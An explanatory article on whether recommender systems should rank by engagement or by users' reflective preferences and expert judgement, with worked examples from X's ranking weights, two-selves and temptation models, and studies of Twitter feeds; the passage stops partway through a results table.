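# Ranking for engagement or for what users endorse: reflective preferences and expert judgement in recommender systems

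## What is a recommender system ranking for?

Recommender systems are software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool. They pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a streaming playlist and the stories in a news app. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, so it can show people news about events they have not heard of and could not search for. Today's systems developed from the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which suggested items to a person that people with similar histories had liked.

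Most recommenders rank items largely by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour on the platform, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included people from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, describes engagement as the core of most recommenders, with many other signals around it. Critics object that what people click on is a poor guide to what they value. They want platforms to rank by what users would say on reflection was worth their time, by expert judgements of quality, or by a mix of both. Most of these proposals would change only the ranking score.

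### From a pool of items to a feed

Before anyone opens the app, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens it, a fast, rough program cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit this person. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code and documentation for its "For You" feed, which draws its candidates mainly from two components. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

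Next, a model takes the user's history and one candidate post and estimates how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, mute the author or report it. X's documentation lists fifteen such reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the fuller code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty.

The system then combines the predictions for each post into a single number, the ranking score, and sorts the posts by it. Most platforms adjust the order afterwards to avoid repetition. On X in August, a second post by the same author kept 62.5% of its score and a third kept 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user did not follow lost a quarter of their score. X kept fifty of the few thousand candidates after scoring and showed the user thirty-five.

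Last, the platform records what the user does with the list and uses that record in later predictions. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-written feature from the system, so the model learns what is relevant from engagement history. This loop has at least two weaknesses. The platform can record reactions only to items it has displayed, and somebody who lingers on a quarrel today will probably be shown more quarrels tomorrow, whatever they thought of the first one.

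### The ranking score

In its simplest form the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(reaction 1) + w₂ × P(reaction 2) + … 

Each P is the model's estimate, from data, of the probability that this user will react to this item in a given way, and each w is a weight that people at the platform choose.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that choice matters. Suppose the score is 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 2 × P(long watch), and the system is choosing between two videos for the top slot, one showing a quarrel and the other giving practical instructions.

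| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(long watch) | Score | P("worth my time") | Score with the survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Practical guide | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 1.78 |

The user is more likely to like the guide and to watch it for a long time. The quarrel still ranks higher because comments add 0.50 points to its score and only 0.10 to the guide's. That 0.40 lead outweighs the 0.13 the quarrel loses on the other two terms.

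If the platform also predicts the probability that the user would, if asked, call each video worth their time, and adds it to the score with a weight of 1, the guide moves ahead, 1.78 to 1.55. With a weight of v on the survey term, the quarrel scores 1.35 + 0.20v and the guide 1.08 + 0.70v, so the guide ranks first once v passes 0.27 ÷ 0.50, or 0.54. At a weight of 0.3, the platform could truthfully say that it ranks with user surveys, but the quarrel would still come first.

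The platform could also have promoted the guide without a survey, by cutting the weight on comments from 5 to anything below about 1.6. Reweighting engagement works here because the model predicts different reactions to the two videos. If it predicted the same likes, comments and watch time for both, they would get the same score under any engagement weights, and the platform would need a non-engagement signal (any ranking input other than engagement) to rank one above the other.

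Real weights look stranger than these. In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Many people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the score much. A 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.234 from the score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds.

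Platforms also revise their weights often. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. In early December, the public code still gave points for likes and replies. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, a larger penalty than the −43.2 in August. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, such posts earn nothing for the replies they are likely to get, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched the rule on.

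The people who set the weights in a ranking score may have aims beyond the score itself. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes four levels at which a platform can "maximise" something. The lowest is the ranking score, which contains predictions such as clicks. The second is the results of one- or two-week A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of the product and which teams use to decide whether to launch a change. The third is team goals over six to twelve months, and the highest is company figures such as revenue and the number of people who open the app each day. A company can therefore rank by engagement while caring about it only as a means of keeping users. But there is no agreed way to find the weights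 that keep the most users over the long run. It would take many large, slow experiments, and past records mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

### Choosing, saying and endorsing

Ranking by engagement relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, which is what a person is taken to want because they chose it. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and reflective preference is what they would endorse after thinking it over. Suppose a man watches forty minutes of video-game clips at midnight. His revealed preference is for clips. He ticks "science" on a settings page, so that is his stated preference. When he reflects the next morning, he might decide that ten minutes of clips were a pleasant end to the day, that the other thirty kept him up too late, and that he ticked "science" mainly because it sounded good.

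Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction between stating and reflecting in *Compass*, a study of a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. In their account, people often have no finished preference to report, so they work one out by considering their goals and how they want to spend their attention, and revise it as those goals change. A settings page that someone fills in once will miss most of this process.

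*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement more formally, as the degree to which a person still supports a whole course of events when judging it from their preferences at a later time T. The verdict then depends on T, since the man with the clips may feel one way at breakfast and another after a year. A harder problem is that if a year of watching changes his tastes, his later approval may be partly a product of the viewing he is judging. Researchers mostly use a simpler measure and ask people, some time after they saw an item, whether it was worth their time.

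*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes the gap between what users do and what they endorse to speed, because clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, a tendency that models of impulsive choice formalise. Stray and colleagues add that people also choose badly because they lack information, face pressure or have come to expect little. But survey answers are also imperfect, because the wording of a question changes the results and respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. Behavioural data is also many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey data, which largely explains why platforms built their rankings on it.

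### Four targets and four meanings of "quality"

A platform can rank content for engagement, user endorsement, expert judgement or some benefit to society, and people who say feeds should show "higher-quality" content may mean any of these.

In pure engagement ranking, a good item is simply one likely to draw the reactions that carry high weights, so "quality" has no separate meaning. User-endorsed quality is how worthwhile a user judges an item to be on reflection. It depends on both the item and the person. For example, a video on mending a tap is worth the time of someone with a dripping tap, but of hardly anyone else. Facebook tried to measure this kind of quality when it asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time".

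Expert-informed ranking treats quality as a property of the item or its source, the same for every viewer. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, and a recommender can use those ratings directly or use a model trained to imitate them. The industry uses the word "quality" more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality metric as any score that is independent of the viewer and has a clear good or bad direction, and their examples include informativeness, toxicity, nudity and spam. These scores come from paid raters, classifiers or hard-coded rules. A rater following a company's guidelines is doing a different job from an editor or a doctor, so a platform that ranks by "quality scores" may be using very little expertise.

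Social aims extend to people other than the viewer, including some who never use the platform. The best-known attempt to build such an aim into a feed is bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. One user's answer cannot settle whether an item is good in this sense, because that depends on whether people on different sides of a divide approve of it. Twitter's Birdwatch, now Community Notes, gave priority to user-written corrections that drew support from both sides of whatever divided people over a tweet. A 2020 internal Facebook study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that comments engaging a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments engaging a uniform one. The Facebook method used ordinary engagement but took account of who had engaged, so a platform's use of likes and replies does not by itself show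 what it is ranking for.

These four targets often produce similar rankings, and a single score can combine them. But they rank some items differently, such as a long, harrowing report on a distant war. Few users finish it, and some who do will say they would rather not have seen it. An editor may still rate it the most important story of the day, while a bridging rule may push it down because partisans are so sharply divided over it.

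### Where the criticism came from

The criticism that recommenders rely on the wrong evidence began within the field. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016), Ekstrand and Willemsen objected to building and testing recommenders almost entirely on what users do. They granted that behaviour predicts further behaviour very well, but worried about what such predictions leave out. Their main example, taken from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, was that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish between a viewer who got value from the service and one who was addicted to it.

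Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possibilities when users say one thing and do another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the recommender should ignore what they say and follow what they do. Or the user may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case following what they do reinforces it. The paper's strongest point is that these cases call for opposite rankings but can produce the same data, so collecting more clicks would not show which one applies. Ekstrand and Willemsen had little evidence that asking users what they want helps. They cited a news recommender that did better when it used people's explicit subscriptions, but much of the paper proposes research that others had yet to do.

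Three years later, Vendrov and Nixon made the argument to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. In a 2019 forum post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, they wrote that the big platforms optimise measures "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They wanted recommenders to serve a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the user would want with more information and more time to deliberate. They also saw this work as practice for the larger problem of making advanced AI pursue human goals, since recommenders already have to learn what people want from imperfect feedback, and have millions of users to learn from.

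Their estimate of the stakes was rough. They put time on recommender-driven services at about 100 million person-years a year, guessed that better ranking would improve that time by 1%, and calculated that a million years of healthy life were being lost annually. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. In 2021 they added a note conceding that evidence tying concrete harms such as political radicalisation to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", though they thought their main argument still held.

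Stray and colleagues asked what recommenders should optimise for instead of engagement. A recommender needs some quantity to rank items by, and a list of harms to avoid does not supply one. With help from about forty members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies and civil society groups, they compiled a list of values that a recommender might serve and described how a team could turn one into a measurement. They also showed how these values can conflict. For example, a platform might infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research suggests that dieting videos harm such people. Neither clicks nor stated preferences are enough to decide whether the platform should refuse to show dieting videos that the user has asked for.

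Academic research has been slow to follow. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) revisited a 2011 critique of the field's methods and found most of the faults still there in subtler forms. The metrics had changed, they wrote, but "optimization on historical data still dominates". Ekstrand had by then been making a version of this case for nine years. Platforms had moved somewhat further. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024, five of the seven companies said they were already asking users about individual items.

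## How can giving people what they choose leave them worse off?

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) prove that a platform can make its users worse off even if it wants only to make them happy, when all it has to go on is what they do. Regretted hours on a platform therefore need not come from a company putting advertising revenue ahead of its users. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest who emptied the bowl may have loved the crisps, or she may have been hoping that somebody would take them away.

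Economists have long explained such lapses by treating one person as two selves, one impulsive and one far-sighted. Kleinberg and colleagues apply this idea to a feed, which lets them calculate when longer sessions indicate happier users and when they indicate less happy ones.

### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two decision-makers share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and cares about the whole visit. Four numbers describe the situation:

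- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, it gets nothing from any later item.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
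- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the same time, such as sleeping or talking to a friend.

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

A visit then has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the user gives up the alternative and system 2 gets nothing in return. Adding the phases together gives:

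net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net value comes out negative, system 2 keeps the user away and both quantities are zero.

With q = 0.9, v = 1.2 and W = 1, the user wants ten items on average, and each is worth 0.2 more than the alternative, so a visit with no unwanted items has a net value of 2. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

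| p | Unwanted items per visit | Net value of a visit | What the platform records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 items |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 11 items |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 12 items |
| 0.8 | 4 | −2 | no visit |

Each increase in p up to 2/3 looks like progress to the platform, but the user gains less and less from visiting. Beyond that point, engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

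They use the sudden drop to explain why some people quit "cold turkey", and point out that these people are often among a platform's heaviest users. At p = 0.8 the user would still enjoy a ten-item visit, but can only choose between fourteen items and none, and none is better. Somebody who deletes an app they enjoy may therefore be acting sensibly. A video embedded in a friend's message can undermine this defence, because the user sees the content before system 2 has decided whether to visit the platform.

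### What session length leaves out

Suppose an A/B test raises the average session from ten items to eleven. p may have gone from 0 to 0.5, which would cut the net value of a visit from 2 to 1. Or q may have risen from 0.9 to about 0.91, in which case users want eleven items and get a net value of 2.2. The platform records the same result in both cases, so it can't tell from that result which change occurred. A charity that built a browser extension to reorder the feed by the user's past activity would have the same problem, despite its good intentions.

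A user's response to a single item is just as ambiguous. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and recommenders, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more of them. He may have found this one merely eye-catching and have no preference, or he may prefer the kind he skipped, or think both are a waste of time. He may have been watching in irritation, or not watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him.

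Platforms set p, q and v indirectly, by choosing features such as topic, length and style. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations of the three numbers the "content manifold", which can be pictured as a curve or surface in a space whose axes are p, q and v. In the table, the platform changed only p. In practice, the qualities often change together, because material that appeals to system 1 can also be more enjoyable for system 2.

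Suppose v equals 1.2 + 0.4p, with q and W as before. Making the content more moreish now helps at first. Net value rises from 2 at p = 0 to a peak of 3 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.84, where sessions last more than fifteen items. Session length keeps rising after net value peaks. A rule against anything that appeals to impulse would also be a mistake here, since it would keep net value at 2 when it could be 3.

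Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most useful content, the most engaging content must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second condition can hold without any impulsiveness. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary, gives the example of somebody looking for a tutorial. One clear video solves the problem quickly, whereas a series of confusing ones keeps the person watching. In the model, with p set to zero throughout, clear tutorials (q = 0.5, v = 3) hold the user for two items and are worth 4, while muddled ones (q = 0.9, v = 1.2) hold the user for ten and are worth 2.

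Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, because longer sessions then mostly reflect longer-lasting interest. Under these conditions, the theorem limits how much users can lose when a platform maximises session length. If p never exceeds 0.05, every v lies within 0.01 of 1.2, and the best content for the user produces ten-item sessions, the loss is at most about 0.26. But the limit rises quickly as v varies more. If v can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the limit is about 2.07, more than the net value of an entire ten-item visit at v = 1.2. Few real platforms have content uniform enough for the theorem to guarantee a small loss.

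Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using occasional satisfaction surveys to find out which sort of content a platform has. An analyst needs to compare satisfaction between versions of the feed, because comparing long sessions with short ones within a single version can mislead. In the running example at p = 0.5, their formulas give a twenty-item session an average net value of about 2.5 and a four-item session about −0.2, because people who stay for twenty items have mostly wanted to. The analyst could conclude from this that longer sessions are better, even though raising p from 0 to 0.5 had halved the value of the average visit.

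Design features also change p and v. Autoplay raises p because it removes a moment at which system 2 could step in. A suggested break lowers p, but it also lowers v a little, because the break has no value to somebody who is enjoying the feed. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they had probably stayed on impulse, whereas a feed that hardly anyone leaves at a break was not very moreish.

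Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. Items arrive at random from a fixed mix, tastes never change, and users correctly foresee how much a visit will be worth to them. The model also omits an effect that formal theories of addiction usually include, in which past consumption changes how much a person enjoys later consumption. The researchers did not measure p on any real platform. They show that engagement and welfare can diverge even when the platform means well, but not how often this happens.

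### Can users train the algorithm instead?

In Kleinberg's model, the user can only stay or leave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who tries to teach the algorithm what she wants. Her system 2 decides whether to start an item, and her system 1 determines how long she stays with it. The algorithm offers whatever it predicts will hold her longest.

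One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engrossing and distracting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she listens for ten minutes each time she accepts the singer and four minutes each time she accepts calm music. If she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm. Each time she refuses, she gives up songs she enjoys. The algorithm has also learned from other listeners, some of whom do want the singer, so it may take a while to distinguish her from them.

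Whether the effort succeeds depends on how far ahead she plans. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, and that users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while the rest end up going along with what it offers. The horizon can be long, but it shortens considerably if users can send a signal designed to take a little extra effort, such as a click on an otherwise useless button. The click lets them express strong disinterest without refusing the item. Shirali assumes that the algorithm has already learned how each type of user behaves, and that system 2 never makes mistakes when deciding what to start.

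### Enrichment, temptation and the other things one could be doing

The harm discussed so far has mainly been staying too long, but people offered a menu may also pick the wrong item. Kleinberg and colleagues touch on this when they extend their model to a page of suggested videos. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching system 1, a page of five has a 67% chance that at least one will. A longer menu therefore gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely that system 2 will do the choosing. A platform that sets the number of suggestions by engagement will often show too many, though not always, because system 2 may respond to a longer menu by becoming choosier about staying.

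Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build a whole model around the choice between items. Each item has two qualities for a given user. Enrichment is the value that the user really wants to get out of it, and temptation is its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = L × enrichment + (1 − L) × temptation

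L lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user can always choose something off the platform, such as another app, a book or going to bed. Anwar and colleagues call this the outside option.

Here is an example with L = 0.3, so that temptation counts for more than twice as much as enrichment.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
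|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Explainer | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Clip | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Outside option | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |

If a platform that cares about enrichment offers only the documentary, the user turns to the outside option, which scores 5.5 against the documentary's 4.1, and gets an enrichment of 2. Offering only the clip gives 3, and offering only the explainer gives 6, the best result available. If the platform adds the clip beside the explainer, the user picks the clip and enrichment falls from 6 to 3. An extra option can do any amount of harm in a model with temptation, whereas in an ordinary model of choice the user can ignore it and loses at most the time spent looking at it.

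If the documentary is offered beside the explainer, the user still chooses the explainer. The user passes over the documentary because of what it competes with, and could choose it in other circumstances. One of the authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight.

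Sometimes a recommender serves the user best by recommending nothing. Suppose the user is a student whose outside option is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1. Revising has a choice score of 3.7, so the student would choose any of the platform's three items over it and end up worse off. A recommender that maximised enrichment would recommend nothing, or something dull enough that the student would go back to revising. A company whose revenue depends on viewing time has little reason to build such a recommender.

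### The best rule, and how far the tests support it

A platform cannot know what else a user might do at a given moment. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is still "locally greedy". In each round, the platform recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone, counting what the user gets from either accepting it or going elsewhere.

Suppose the outside option is the one in the table on some evenings and a duller one on others, with a choice score below 4.1 but the same enrichment of 2. If the system recommends the explainer, the user chooses it every evening and gets an enrichment of 6. If it recommends the documentary, the user gets 9 on evenings when the outside option is duller, but takes the outside option on the rest and gets 2. The documentary is therefore the better recommendation if the outside option is duller on more than 4/7 of evenings,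 or about 57%. Showing both would not help, because the user would choose the explainer every time.

The proof depends on being able to reorder any plan. If a plan doesn't start with the currently best item, the platform can move that item to the front without losing expected enrichment, because watching one film is assumed not to change the value of the others. This is a strong assumption, since a beginner's lecture can make an advanced one worth watching, and a night of clips may change what somebody wants the next day. In either case the platform would have to plan ahead.

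The rule also requires knowledge that no platform has. Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment and temptation from the difference between ratings and choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. The platform must also find out how enriching its users' alternatives are on average, perhaps through a short survey.

They tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 artificial users, 250 items and 100 outside options. Most users had an L near 0.25 when choosing and a corresponding weight near 0.75 when rating. Each algorithm ran for 50 rounds after 25 warm-up rounds of random recommendations, and the researchers repeated the simulation five times. The new method produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, by temptation, by ratings or by clicks. This held whether the platform's items were on average better or worse for users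 than the outside options, and when the algorithm had to estimate the hidden quantities from past data.

When users' outside options were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks gave them more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by enrichment itself, because clickable items kept them away from something worse. This result complicates the case against engagement ranking. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a user whose alternative is online gambling. A lecture on language models will not hold that person's attention but a cat video will, and an episode of *MythBusters* would be better than either.

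These simulated users behave exactly as people do in the model, so it is not surprising that a rule designed for that model succeeds. With full information, the theorem practically guarantees it. The runs with estimated quantities are more informative, as is a further check in which a few items had extreme values, but in both cases the simulated users still followed the formula.

Anwar and colleagues also tested their method with MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens does not record which films users saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings and counted films outside their sample as outside options. They also assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, not temptation. They then treated their estimates of users' preferences as correct and simulated 50 rounds of viewing,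 so no real person chose a film from the method's list. In this simulation, their method again beat recommenders based on ratings and on clicks.

They also caution that the model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where a person picks something to watch, better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same act. For social feeds, the model of Kleinberg and colleagues is probably more useful.

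### Is the reflective self the real one?

Both models define what makes a user better off by the user's reflective preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. In a conference poster, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan more bluntly call them the agent's "true preferences".

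Their formula subtracts the full W for each unwanted item, however much the user enjoys it at the time. If we instead count that enjoyment as a pleasure of e per item, the loss falls to W − e. In the running example with p = 0.8, a visit is then worth −2 if e is 0, 0 if e is 0.5, and 2 if e is 1. So the same fourteen items could leave the user worse or better off, depending on how much weight we give to enjoyment that the user later disowns, and session length can't settle how much weight to give it.

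Sometimes the weight makes no difference. If we treat temptation in the second model as pleasure and add it to enrichment, the explainer, which is fun as well as useful, still beats the clip unless a point of temptation is worth more than 1.5 points of enrichment. Cases like this, where a platform can serve both selves fairly well, are the easiest for reformers.

Brown offers a philosophical argument for favouring reflective preferences, based on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things we want, and second-order desires, which are about what we want to want. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't has a conflict between the two. Frankfurt argues that people make some of their desires more truly their own by endorsing them, so someone who keeps giving in to the others is in a sense estranged from himself. Brown concludes that ranking feeds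 by behaviour works against authenticity by design, because behaviour is poor evidence of second-order desires.

Like Barua and colleagues, Brown accepts that people may form such desires only when something prompts them. In one of the paper's examples, a colleague asks a lawyer whether she always saw herself in law, and she discovers that she would rather be a painter. Brown adds that people still need to understand themselves to form desires that suit them.

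Economists have argued over the same issue. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to think. In one of their examples, a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar over an apple. The time of day gave them no good reason to choose differently for the following week, but that does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

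Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear. If two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake by a standard almost everyone shares. Clicking on a misleading headline is a similar error, because the reader wanted the promised story and did not get it. Watching a clip at midnight instead of a documentary is more like choosing the Mars bar. Critics of engagement ranking often mention the two together, but the complaint about misleading headlines is much easier to defend.

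*The econ within or the econ above* replies to this objection by arguing that one can defend purified preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. The argument relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on the reasoning that produced them. On this view, a user who wants to sleep more, believes that scrolling prevents it and scrolls anyway has a conflict among her own attitudes. This seems right but incomplete, because she could restore consistency either by putting down the phone or by deciding that she does not mind being tired.

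### Reflection also changes with time

If we trust people's reflective judgements over their choices, it matters when they reflect. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people increasingly regret virtuous choices as time passes, because guilt about indulgence fades while the feeling of having missed out persists.

In the working-paper version, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure, either from the previous week or from at least five years earlier, and to rate their present regret from 1 to 7. Among people who had chosen pleasure, average regret was 2.2 for recent choices and 1.4 for old ones. Among those who had chosen work, it was 2.0 and 3.4. Students asked about their winter break showed a similar reversal. Those asked a week afterwards mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved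 more, while those asked about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni looking back forty years regretted their restraint more than either group of students.

The samples were small, and people chose which occasions to recall, so the choices they still remembered after five years were probably not typical. The finding is also unlikely to apply to scrolling, because the trips and parties people regret missing were rare, and few people will wish in old age that they had watched more short videos. Heavy phone use may even have contributed to their missing those events. Still, the studies undermine the idea that a delayed answer is automatically wiser. A platform that asks users the next morning whether last night's viewing was worth their time may be asking just when guilt is strong.

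Guilt and snobbery are hard to separate from considered judgement. Keinan and Kivetz note that necessity and virtue have a higher status than luxury in Western culture, which makes a restrained choice easier to justify to oneself and to others. A user who rates a documentary above a comedy may have got more from it, or may be giving the answer that seems more respectable.

People also differ in how much they value restraint. *True to which self?*, a 2019 paper reporting eleven studies with 3,264 participants, found that the more people rely on reason over feelings, the more satisfied they are after resisting temptation. It attributes the difference to whether people felt true to themselves. People who trust feelings more than reasons might therefore feel that a feed that always favours the sensible option doesn't reflect who they are.

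Outsiders are not well placed to decide on another person's behalf. Garrison, Rivera and colleagues (2023), in *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me*, gave participants hypothetical conflicts between impulse and self-control. People tended to see self-control as more authentic in themselves and impulsive actions as more authentic in others, although one of the follow-up studies only partly reproduced this pattern. They also judged behaviour more authentic when they approved of it. These biases could lead an engineer to assume that clicks show what users are really like, or a critic who approves of long articles to assume that everyone's true self prefers them.

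Neither group of modellers wants to eliminate pleasure. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the best party would still have crisps, and they warn against just minimising regretted use, since a user who never visits has none. Anwar and colleagues write that their recommender follows the user's own wishes rather than imposing a moral view, and that the designer decides only which "self" to serve. They suggest letting users choose at the start between an enrichment recommender and an engagement-based one. They expect users would always choose enrichment, because the self making that choice is the one the enrichment recommender serves.

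The offer is good because it lets users decide instead of the platform. But the prediction holds only if the platform asks users when they are in a reflective mood. The same person might choose the enrichment feed on a Sunday afternoon and switch back at midnight on Tuesday. In the two-selves model, the switch back is a lapse, but it could also be the considered decision of someone who has tried the enrichment feed for two days and found it dull.

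## Do people want what engagement ranking shows them?

People mostly want what engagement ranking shows them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets at the top of their feeds. They wanted to see tweets like 65% of those Twitter's algorithm had picked, and objected to only 13%. Researchers who have looked for a gap between what people choose and what they prefer on reflection have found it mainly in political and hostile posts, and in the number of hours people spend on platforms.

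### Highbrow films and late returns

In an early study of the gap, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) examined the records of an Australian company that posted DVDs to its customers. They scored films on a scale from those people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, to those they simply want to watch, such as action films. Customers kept the "should" films longer. If they rented a "should" film and then a more tempting one, they were also more likely to return the second before the first. Customers returned films out of order about 12% of the time overall, and this pairing raised the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

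This evidence comes from rental records rather than a survey, so customers couldn't exaggerate their taste for documentaries. But the effect on the order of returns is small, and a late return doesn't necessarily mean the customer regretted the choice. Someone who keeps a long film like *Lawrence of Arabia* for months may be waiting for a free evening. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film also shrank as they gained experience with the service, perhaps because they learned what they would watch.

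### Two feeds for the same person

A feed may contain many angry tweets because the algorithm promotes them or because the user follows angry people. To separate these explanations, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023, their participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while a screen hid the tweets from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom the user chose to follow, without any ranking by engagement.

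Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it had changed their view of people on the left and right. Last, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent). People could take part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

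According to the supplement to Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint, 62% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 44% expressed hostility to the author's political opponents, compared with 37%. Across all tweets, anger expressed by tweet authors was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the engagement feed, and hostility was 0.24 higher. The standard deviation here is based on how much the average score varies between users' chronological feeds. Readers also thought worse of their own political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement feed than after reading those from the chronological feed, by 0.17 standard deviations.

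Milli and colleagues had predicted that the engagement feed would leave readers happier and calmer, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring people back. Instead, readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness. The changes were small in absolute terms. Most tweets in either feed made nobody angry, so readers' average anger per tweet rose only from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 4.

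Whether users wanted the tweets depended on the subject:

| Did users want tweets like this? | All tweets, chronological | All tweets, engagement | Political tweets, chronological | Political tweets, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
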